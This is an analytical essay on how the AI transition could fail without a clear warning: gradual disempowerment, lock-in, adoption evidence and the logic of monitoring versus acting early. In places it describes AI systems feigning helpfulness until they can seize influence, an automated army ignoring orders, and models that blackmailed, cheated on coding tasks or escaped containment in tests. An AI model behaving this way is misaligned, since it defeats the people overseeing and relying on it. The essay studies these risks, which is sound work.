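Public warning shots depend on something going visibly wrong. The AI transition could also end badly even if almost every system does what its owner wants and most people have good reason to think life is improving. In that case, there would be no accident to investigate, and nobody could say when people had lost control.

### How people could lose influence while the figures improve

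Christiano described such a future in *What failure looks like* (2019), starting from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Somebody can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and counting which ones work. But they can't rely on trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expected AI to get better at persuasion much faster than at giving good advice.

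When people can't measure a goal, they usually track a measurable proxy instead. A city that wants less crime, for example, tracks reported crime. At first, lowering that figure mostly means preventing crimes. But an AI system that can search through huge numbers of strategies may find that suppressing complaints and hiding police failures lowers it further. People will notice some of these tricks and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complicated, people will need AI to find the tricks, and they will have to judge that AI by measurable results too. Human intentions would gradually stop having much effect on where society was heading.

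Christiano thought there might never be a moment when most people recognised the failure. Many voters would sense that something was wrong without knowing what to demand. Well-informed people would disagree in good faith about whether the AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. People would get richer for a while, and a country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Apparent prosperity would be weak evidence of a good outcome, because it is one of the measurable results the systems would be working to produce.

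He also described a faster ending. Some systems might seek influence for themselves, behave helpfully while they needed people's trust, and stop cooperating during a war or a serious cyberattack, when people could no longer recover. Even this might happen without violence, if generals gave an order and an automated army ignored it. If companies were good at catching small failures, such an ending could be harder to foresee, because society might never see a medium-sized failure.

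In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system seeks power. They think economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these institutions can't run without people. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, and they also need soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

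AI could end the dependence of companies and governments on human workers. A company that had people check every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a government that kept its human officials would worry about rivals that had replaced theirs. Workers and firms would stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make the replacement happen sooner. Each decision could be sensible on its own, and nobody would have to intend the overall result.

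Obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone a generous income. This prevents poverty, but citizens can't live without the payments, and the government no longer needs their taxes. It therefore has less reason to care what they think, and they have to rely on their votes to hold it accountable.

People could lose most of their influence while getting richer. Suppose the whole economy grows by 10 per cent a year but people's income grows by only 3 per cent, with the rest of the growth going to activities that AI systems direct. After 30 years, people's income has risen every year and is about 2.4 times as high, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100 per cent to 14. Rising wages could also give people false reassurance. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and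 then collapse before it is complete.

It is unclear how long such a decline would last. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a world where people had lost only part of their control would be unstable. If people still had AI that did roughly what they wanted, they would use it to build better AI and undo the manipulation. If they could no longer do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano agreed that the slow phase could be brief, lasting perhaps about a year before AI systems took over by force. Even a gradual decline might therefore leave people little time.

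*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming AI progress will continue without interruption. A depression or a popular revolt might well interrupt it, but a pause would help only if people used it to regain influence.

The comparison with oil states also has limits. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them since, so a government can rely less on its citizens' taxes and still serve them. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries, police and army. No country has yet had a government that needs its people for almost nothing, so we don't know how such a government would treat them.

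### Early deadlines and lock-in

Some corrections may become impossible long before any harm appears. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They think people could leave many of the resulting problems to later, better AI, but not those that must be solved before it arrives.

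Early rules can last a long time. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The politicians and chief executives in charge when AI far surpasses human abilities will also mostly have been chosen by voters and boards some years earlier.

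Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one country has clearly won, it no longer has a reason to make this bargain, so countries that wait to see who wins will lose the chance to agree.

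AI could also make lock-in easier. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might change their minds. A regime with an AI workforce could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workers with fresh copies. Two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty so strictly that it still bound them after both came to regret it. Neither step would necessarily look like a disaster at the time, since people might see the loyal workforce as a more efficient civil service and the treaty as a diplomatic success.

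A society could also lock in a pleasant outcome that was far worse than it could have been. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that technological progress raised average incomes by about 1 per cent a year over the last century, which multiplies them by about 2.7 in a hundred years. A country that only doubled its incomes during a compressed century would probably consider the transition a triumph, even though its incomes were about a quarter lower than they would have been with the full increase. Rules that protected an existing industry might have caused the loss, and many of the people who would have benefited might not have been born yet, so they could not object.

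Anyone investigating a missed opportunity has to compare the real world with one that never existed, whereas crash investigators can examine wreckage. If the standard is the best a society could have done, almost any outcome counts as a failure. A missed opportunity in the AI transition matters more if people can't take it later. MacAskill and Moorhouse's most extreme example is the settlement of other star systems, where the first to arrive might be able to keep what they claimed indefinitely.

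### Disagreement about what a good outcome is

Even a complete description of the future might not settle whether the transition had gone well. In one possible world, people live to 120 in comfort. They still vote, but AI systems draft the laws and politicians rarely overrule them. Billions of AI workers do most of the work, and their makers have trained them to enjoy it.

Someone who cares mainly about health and happiness might call this a good outcome, while someone who values self-government for its own sake might call it bad. A third person would want to know whether the AI workers had feelings. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the workers' possible situation to that of factory-farmed chickens, which have no say in how breeders shape them for productivity. Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, so the third person might never get an answer, and an answer would not settle the disagreement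 between the first two.

Another commenter on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, suggested that groups of people might separate and each use AI to build its own utopia. Some of these utopias might be terrible. Others might be bad only because their builders had given up something much better, and the builders would have no reason to notice the loss.

Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want, so a society might come to approve of a future that its members would once have rejected. They compare this situation to that of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom produce more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely than before, yet remain marginal within modern states. They concede that nobody has a compelling picture of how very capable AI could work within human institutions while people kept real influence.

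Whatever their values, hardly anyone wants extinction, and most people want to keep the ability to notice and correct mistakes, because it lets whoever loses an argument today try again later. Judging outcomes by whether people keep that ability isn't neutral, since people who are certain of their values might be happy to lock them in. But it is easier to investigate whether people can still change course than to settle what the best future would be.

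### The case for slow and correctable change

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep that ability. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the slower process by which people and organisations learn to use them. In their view, benefits and harms come mainly from use, so even a sudden advance in a laboratory would affect society gradually. They count electricity as a normal technology, and their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

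For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy for similar reasons. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so AI developers can't simply collect it all and train a model on it.

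Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

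Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition can give businesses a reason to keep people in charge rather than push them out, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. In self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and got ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Where companies can pass the costs of poor safety on to others, regulators can step in, as they eventually did in American mining and meatpacking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, much as factory workers moved from manual tasks to running machines.

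Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They think existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform.

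Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) that the view holds unless and until there is a sharp break, for example through AI that improves itself. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed doesn't refute him, because it concerns invention rather than use. But the finding makes it more urgent to learn whether such a break is coming.

### What the adoption and employment figures show

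In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours because most users used it rarely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these figures as evidence of slow adoption. Mint's *AI jobocalypse* (2026) reports a more recent US Census Bureau survey in which 20 per cent of firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI, as did 37 per cent of those with at least 250. These shares are modest, given that a firm could answer yes if it used AI for anything at all. In November, Lee Vinsel's talk *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) described AI adoption as so normal that it was boring.

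*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from May 2026, replies that slow adoption reflects institutions more than the technology, and that a slow change can still be unlike any before it. The essay compares AI to smartphones and search engines, which spread in years rather than decades. It adds that surveys of adults miss companies that build AI into their software.

The essay's best example is chess. After computers overtook the best human players, enthusiasts argued that a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything. If the same happened in business, careful companies would lose their commercial reason to keep people in charge.

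In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. This is nearly right, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests on a somewhat weaker assumption, because a government could stop depending on most of its citizens even if a minority still did essential work.

The employment figures are just as hard to interpret. The United States lost 92,000 jobs in February 2026, and headlines suggested that AI might soon cause a recession. Mint's *Yes, AI will impact jobs. No, you don’t need to panic* argued that new technology has disrupted whole industries but has never permanently reduced employment across the economy. One month of job losses isn't enough to show which view is right.

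AI might also reduce employment without a visible wave of layoffs. Zawya's *How fast can AI change the workplace?*, a column from February 2026, suggests that many companies will hire less and let their staff shrink as people leave. If a tenth of a company's workers leave each year and it replaces only half of them, it will have 40 per cent fewer workers after ten years without dismissing anyone. In 1961 *Time* magazine quoted a congressman who had much the same concern about automation, that the workers to worry about were those who never got hired. American employment kept growing for decades afterwards, so this possibility is a good reason to track hiring but weak evidence that employment will collapse.

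None of these figures can yet show which view is right, because both predict slow and mostly unremarkable adoption at this stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that once AI can do most jobs well, people will move into new work with real authority over AI systems, while Kulveit and colleagues expect that authority to become a formality.

### Whether people notice slow change

Slow change gives people more time to respond, but only if they notice it before the point of no return. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an index of people's influence over their institutions starts at 100, and that they can't recover once it falls below 30. A clear signal appears when the index reaches 50, and people then need four years to agree and act. If the index falls by 10 points a year, they have only two years, which is too few. If it falls by 2 points a year, they have ten, which is more than enough.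 But if the signal appears only at 20, they are too late at any speed, because the index has already fallen below 30.

The signal might also depend on how fast the index falls. People often compare the present with the recent past, so suppose they become alarmed only when the index drops by at least 15 points within five years. A fall of 10 points a year would alarm them after 18 months, but a fall of 2 points a year never would, because the index would drop only 10 points in any five years. They would get used to each new level and still lose their influence.

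Which of these is more realistic depends on the kind of harm. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can usually identify the product and the company responsible, and a slow rollout gives regulators time to learn from each crash. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media has gone differently. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. A gradual loss of influence would be more like social media, with many small causes and no single company to blame. Slow adoption is therefore reassuring about accidents and job losses that people can trace to their cause, but much less so about a loss of influence.

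Measurements against a fixed baseline would help, because they don't depend on anyone's memory. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track how well voting and other democratic methods still influence policy. Kapoor and colleagues plan to study disruption in labour markets and to measure specific benefits and harms, so people on both sides want much of the same evidence.

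These measures have weaknesses. Nobody knows what level of AI decision-making would be dangerous, and the same figure could reflect helpful tools or managers who approve whatever the software proposes. Christiano's problem would also return if companies or governments tried to make the figures look good. An organisation could check more directly by occasionally taking a task back from AI to see whether its staff can still do it and whether anyone has the authority to change how the system works. This would test whether people can still correct mistakes, an ability they could lose while every service runs smoothly.

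People also have to act on what they find. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (Persuasion, July 2026), Narayanan stressed that people have a lot of collective power to shape how AI affects their professions and democracy. A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that institutions sometimes identify a failure correctly but respond slowly, or not at all because they fear liability. The baseline is easiest to record now, while most organisations still employ people who remember how to do the work without AI.

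## What the absence of a clear signal implies

By early December 2026, many people were alarmed about the AI transition, but no signal had been clear enough to convince most decision-makers that it was heading for a bad outcome. Whether this should reassure anyone depends on how likely such a signal would have been by now if things were going badly.

### How far silence should change a probability

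Suppose that before looking for a signal, someone assigns probability p to the world being on a bad path, one that leads to a bad outcome unless people change course. Let q be the chance that a clear signal would have appeared by now if the path is bad, and f the chance of a false alarm by now if the path is good.

Imagine 1,000 possible worlds, with p = 0.2, q = 0.7 and f = 0.1. The path is bad in 200 of them. A clear signal has appeared in 140 of those, which leaves 60 silent. Of the 800 worlds on a good path, 80 have had a false alarm and 720 are silent. Someone who has seen no signal must be in one of the 780 silent worlds, and 60 of those are on a bad path, so the probability of a bad path is now 60/780, or about 7.7 per cent. In general, the probability after silence is

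p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

In every row of the table, p is 0.2 and f is 0.1, and only q varies. The last column gives the probability of a bad path if a clear signal had appeared instead.

| q | Probability after silence | Probability after a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.7% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 11% |

Silence is very reassuring in the first row but barely reassuring in the second. When q equals f, a signal is equally likely on either path, so its absence is not evidence for either. In the last row, silence makes a bad path slightly more likely. This could happen if companies on a good path reported every fault openly, turning small ones into scandals, while companies on a bad path concealed their strongest models and their failures.

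The other quantities matter less to the argument. Lowering f from 0.1 to zero lowers the result only from 7.7 per cent to 7.0 per cent. Two people who start with the same p can still disagree sharply about what to conclude from the quiet years, nearly always because they disagree about q.

Different theories of how AI could go wrong imply different values of q. It should be fairly high if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, but it is low if dangerous systems would hide their intentions or if people would lose their influence too gradually to notice. It also depends on how far AI has advanced by now. Shah's estimates for warning shots applied only once AI systems capable of the damage were already doing significant work, so his theory implies a much lower q before then.

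Most people find more than one theory plausible. Suppose the 20 per cent consists of 10 per cent for a loud kind of danger, with q = 0.7, and 10 per cent for a quiet kind, with q = 0.05. After silence, the total falls to about 15 per cent, and three-quarters of that is the quiet kind. A second silent period with the same chances would lower the total only to about 13 per cent. As the silence continues, the quiet kind makes up more of the remaining danger, so further silence should be less reassuring.

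An estimate that counts the absence of a clear signal as evidence should also count ambiguous incidents, such as the break-ins of 2026, which did not move most decision-makers. If such incidents are twice as likely on a bad path as on a good one, even among worlds without a clear signal, they raise the 7.7 per cent to about 14 per cent.

### "Nothing has happened, so the worriers were wrong"

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He said the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. He added that the race was highly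 dynamic, so this could change (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

Sacks at least named a theory and something it predicted. Anyone confident that one company would be far ahead by mid-2025 should have become much less so. But *AI 2027*, published four months before Sacks wrote, placed the arrival of superintelligence in 2027, so a close race in August 2025 was not evidence against it. A close race also doesn't reassure people who share the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that competition will push humans out of decisions. And the AI-driven speed-up that METR later measured at Anthropic began two months after Sacks wrote.

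Another version of the argument is based on past false alarms. Astral Codex Ten describes people who say that safety researchers feared models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then models trained with 10²⁴, and that both turned out to be safe. Whether this record discredits the researchers depends on what they predicted.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one of the next ten increases in computing power will be dangerous, and that the danger is equally likely to come at any of the ten. At the start, each increase has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. After five safe increases, the chance that any danger lies ahead has fallen to 33 per cent, but the chance that it comes at the very next increase has risen to 6.7 per cent. Sceptics are therefore right that the overall worry should shrink, though the next increase still deserves more care than the first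 one did, as worriers claim. If someone had instead put the risk at 50 per cent for each increase, five safe ones in a row would be strong evidence against their estimate, because the chance of such a run would have been only about 3 per cent.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Other people find it reassuring that nobody knows what will happen. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander used the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the argument that nobody can predict anything about a situation, and therefore it will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023).

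Cowen argued that nobody foresaw the long-run effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also suspected that long arguments about the future tend towards pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a working society would hold together.

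Cowen's position is better than "it will be fine". He expected great upheavals, with more good than bad, and he supported alignment research and had funded some of it. He argued for going ahead mainly because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so people could not choose to keep things as they were. AI might at least bring large benefits and help with other dangers. In a podcast two months later, which he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power.

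Alexander looked for a stronger argument for the agnosticism and considered three. One was that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so the base rate is low. In response, he asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The fact that no starship had killed humanity before would reassure nobody. The base rate also depends on the comparison. One person can cite a hundred major inventions that humanity has survived, while another can cite about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species appeared and its predecessor died out each time. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to prefer either comparison, so anyone who relies on one has to argue for it.

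The second argument was that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. But the number of outcomes depends on how finely someone divides them, and listing a dozen more kinds of friendly alien, such as scientists, missionaries or traders, would not make the ship any safer. The third argument was that people should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had yet done the studies.

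Alexander's objections to inferring safety from ignorance succeed, but his own rule for ignorance is weaker. He wrote that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Someone totally uncertain about AI would then have to give 50 per cent each to extinction, to permanent rule by a small group, and to general freedom and prosperity. These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to 150 per cent. Alexander found the same problem with counting outcomes in Cowen's argument. Ignorance supports neither a low probability nor a high one. Alexander's own figure for extinction, 33 per cent, came from thinking about the particular case, as any usable figure must.

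Cowen's comparison could hold even if the extinction scenario isn't unlikely, but it relies on predictions that AI will help with other dangers, that the United States will keep its lead, and that international cooperation is out of reach. The United States and China have since set up a dialogue on AI risks, which is slight evidence against the last prediction. Even if the old stability is over, people can still choose between faster and slower ways of developing AI, some of which may be more dangerous than others.

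### Whether anything could count against the worry

The absence of a clear signal can't count against a theory that predicts no signal whatever happens. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they begin by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, not for proof that one already exists.

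Barnett and colleagues' main complaint concerns friendly behaviour. Millions of people use AI every day, and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies trained the models repeatedly until they sounded friendly, so this reveals little about the models' goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and nobody should take the second idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

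The cookie example supports a different conclusion. The cookies are almost no evidence of innocence, because a poisoner would bring them too. People eat them because they already know that very few colleagues are poisoners, which means that p, as used above, is low. Yudkowsky and Soares think p is high for AI, and the analogy can't settle whether they are right.

Yudkowsky and Soares also count some behaviour as evidence for their side. Barnett and colleagues list six examples they give, including a model that attempted blackmail, one that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusions. Counting the bad behaviour and dismissing the good can be consistent, though it may look unfair. Suppose a model with safe goals behaves well in 98 per cent of interactions and a model with dangerous goals behaves well in 94 per cent. One bad interaction then triples the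 odds that the goals are dangerous, while one good interaction lowers them by only about 4 per cent.

But small reductions add up. Fifty independent good interactions would cut the odds by a factor of eight. Conversations with one model are far from independent because the same training shaped all of them. Good behaviour across many models and unfamiliar situations should still lower the odds somewhat. It would have no effect only if dangerous models behaved exactly as well as safe ones, and then the six examples would need another explanation.

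Barnett and colleagues say the six examples fit human drives better than alien ones, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They add that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AI that is morally similar to humans. This argument is only partly comforting, because plenty of people would refuse to give any human that much power.

Their own theory predicts a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and developers notice the problems and correct them. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. This prediction implies a fairly high q. The November 2026 reports of internal models that were hard to contain in tests are roughly what they should expect. The theory will gain support if developers fix such problems and the fixes carry over to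 stronger models, and lose support if the same problems keep coming back in those models.

The concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people named findings that would shift their views a little, and Christiano made his checkable prediction about economic growth. Yudkowsky and Soares have been less specific about what would change their minds. Their comparison with Apollo 1 suggests that they would be reassured if engineers understood a model well enough to trace its failures to a cause. But it would help if they said in advance how they would interpret a result such as Mythos 5.2 leaving its permitted area in tests far less often than Mythos 5 did. Otherwise, they can explain a fall in the rate as the model getting better at hiding its behavior, and a rise as confirmation of their concerns.

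The claim that AI will turn out badly may be true even if nobody can test it in advance, and the claim that it will turn out well is just as hard to test. This difficulty is a reason for both sides to be less confident, especially the people who are most certain.

### The anthropic shadow

There is one more reason people give for distrusting a quiet record, which is that the dead keep no records. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that survivors therefore underestimate how often disasters happen. ("Anthropic" here means having to do with the conditions for observers to exist, and has no connection with the company.)

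Ćirković and colleagues gave the example of a supervolcano. Suppose an enormous eruption has a 50 per cent chance of occurring in a given million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Out of 100 planets like Earth, 50 have no eruption and 50 have one, but people survive on only 5 of those. Observers therefore exist on 55 planets, and only 5 of these, about 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive a disaster, every observer would find no trace of one in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that such a record should give people no confidence.

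The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this leaves out half of the evidence. Surviving for a long time is itself evidence that the danger is low. He compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who watches from Mars and would have existed whatever happened here. Both know the same facts about Earth's history, so they should draw the same conclusion about its volcanoes, even though Jack could not have seen a fatal eruption.

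An invented example shows how the two effects cancel. Earth is either a quiet planet, with a 10 per cent chance of an eruption in each period, or a violent one, with a 50 per cent chance, and each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. Surviving ten periods is about 154 times as likely on the quiet planet. Among the survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely on the violent planet, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Dividing 154 by 3.9 gives odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of the quiet planet. Simply counting one eruption in ten periods, with no correction for the anthropic shadow, gives the same odds.

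Thomas acknowledges that his argument depends on a disputed view about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. But very little of the dispute matters for AI. Ćirković and colleagues were writing mainly about natural hazards whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash, and they noted that deep history generally provides little evidence about dangers people create. The anthropic shadow distorts estimates based on counts of past events, and nobody estimates the risk of the AI transition by counting earlier ones.

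Extending the idea to AI takes much stronger assumptions. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, Karlin argues that worlds which survive the arrival of AGI will contain far more observers than worlds which don't, so people alive today are probably in a world that survives. If AGI is close and very dangerous, then something may be about to delay it, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Karlin acknowledges that he is assuming this kind of reasoning is valid. Nobody can use it to check which world they are in, and anyone who relied on it would be expecting a delay because they needed one to survive.

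If Thomas is right, people can treat humanity's survival so far as ordinary evidence, but it is weak because few people expected AI to kill everyone this early. Someone who gave a bad path a 20 per cent chance, and thought such a path had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone by the end of 2026, should lower the 20 per cent to about 19.7 if everyone survives until then.

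## When monitoring is worth more than acting early

A lack of warning signs so far is weak evidence, so people must choose between acting on what they already know and watching for something clearer. Decision theorists compare these options by calculating the value of information, which is how much better someone expects to do by deciding after seeing a piece of evidence rather than before. Evidence has no value in this sense if it arrives too late to use, or if the person would make the same choice whatever it showed.

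In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use it as an example of uncertainty that further measurement can remove. The asteroid would either hit or miss, and more observations settled which. Monitoring was clearly the right choice, because the answer would come years before 2032 and would decide whether anyone needed to act. The paper contrasts this with an estimated 10 per cent chance of nuclear war within a decade, which more observation is unlikely to resolve.

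Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment resembles the asteroid, because research may show whether the risk is real. If they are right, monitoring AI could be very valuable. But astronomers knew when the asteroid might hit, whereas nobody knows when it will be too late to change the outcome of the AI transition.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, while studying decisions that destroy natural areas. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs is often a reason to restrict the activity that causes them. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible decisions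 too often, even if they don't mind taking risks, because the averages leave out the option to wait, learn more and then choose.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains this with a forest that a government can either keep or clear for farming. In figures adapted from that example, farmland yields 80 in the first period and 120 in the second. The forest yields 20 in the first period and has an equal chance of yielding 300 or 40 in the second. The higher yield might come from valuable genetic information in the forest.

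Clearing the forest now is worth 200, and keeping it forever is worth 20 + 170, or 190, so clearing looks better if the government must choose now. If it waits one period, it will learn what the forest is worth. It can then keep the forest if that value is 300, or clear it for a return of 120 if the value is 40. Waiting is therefore worth 20 + (300 + 120)/2, or 230. The additional 30 is the quasi-option value, the extra worth of keeping a reversible choice open when people will learn more later.

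Waiting gains nothing if the government will never find out what the forest is worth. Waiting also has no advantage if the government can easily regrow the forest, since it could farm the land in the meantime. Even when quasi-option value exists, it may not matter most. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary value correctly.

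Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided. This is only partly true of AI, because researchers learn a lot about AI systems by building and using them. A government that stopped all development would also slow its own learning.

Economists have disagreed about how widely the result holds. It is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to clear a forest, and some later papers suggested that it often fails when people can choose how much to invest. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that it still holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Fisher was defending his own result, but the paper does show that the result doesn't require some of the conditions others had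 thought necessary.

### Irreversibility on both sides

A catastrophe would be permanent, so the forest argument seems to favour holding back dangerous AI systems until people know more. An AI company could use the same argument to say that governments should delay regulation until they know more. An early law may create an agency, and firms that profit from the rules, and both will resist repeal. A patient who dies while regulators hold back a useful medical system can't benefit from it later.

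Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the same conflict over pollution. A power company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait, but the damage from the smoke may be permanent, which is a reason to start now. He discusses a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which pollution never goes away. If the full cost of controls can be recovered, people who expect to learn faster should pollute less at first. If some of it can't, uncertainty could justify either more pollution or less. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't settle when to act, because acting and waiting usually both have consequences that can't be undone.

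Environmental economists still disagree about whether the permanence of policy costs matters more than the permanence of environmental damage. Charles Sims says it often does. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, reports that in realistic climate models the permanence of the damage usually matters more. He adds that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when they learn slowly and may soon pass a tipping point. AI at the end of 2026 looks closer to the second case, since progress has accelerated while the strongest models have become harder to measure.

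An exercise in Scheidegger's lecture notes shows how easily delay can use up the value of learning. A planner has to decide how far to cut emissions without knowing how strongly the climate will respond. Suppose that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world by either 2 or 4 degrees, with equal chances, and that the planner can find out which by waiting. In his model, waiting stops being worthwhile once it raises the cost of a given cut by more than

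(variance that the evidence removes) / (average warming)² = 1/9,

or about 11 per cent. The limit is this low because the planner can choose a middling cut at once, which won't be badly wrong in either case. Evidence is worth more when a measure is all-or-nothing, such as halting the training of the largest models, because a wrong guess then costs more.

### Waiting and acting compared

The example from the previous section can show when a government should wait. As before, the chance p of a bad path is 0.2, the chance f of a false alarm on a good path is 0.1, and q is the chance of a clear signal on a bad path. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a bad outcome causes a loss of 100 and acting causes a loss of 10, and that early action always works. Acting now then causes a loss of 10, and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100, or 20.

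A government that waits will act only if it sees a signal. Let s be the chance that this late response works, which requires both that it finishes before the point of no return and that it is the right response. The expected cost of waiting is

p[q(10 + (1 − s)100) + (1 − q)100] + (1 − p)f(10).

Suppose q = 0.9 and s = 1. If the path is bad, the government has a 90 per cent chance of seeing the signal and acting at a loss of 10, and a 10 per cent chance of missing it and losing 100. This adds 0.2 × (9 + 10), or 3.8, to the expected loss. False alarms add 0.8 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.8, which brings the total to 4.6.

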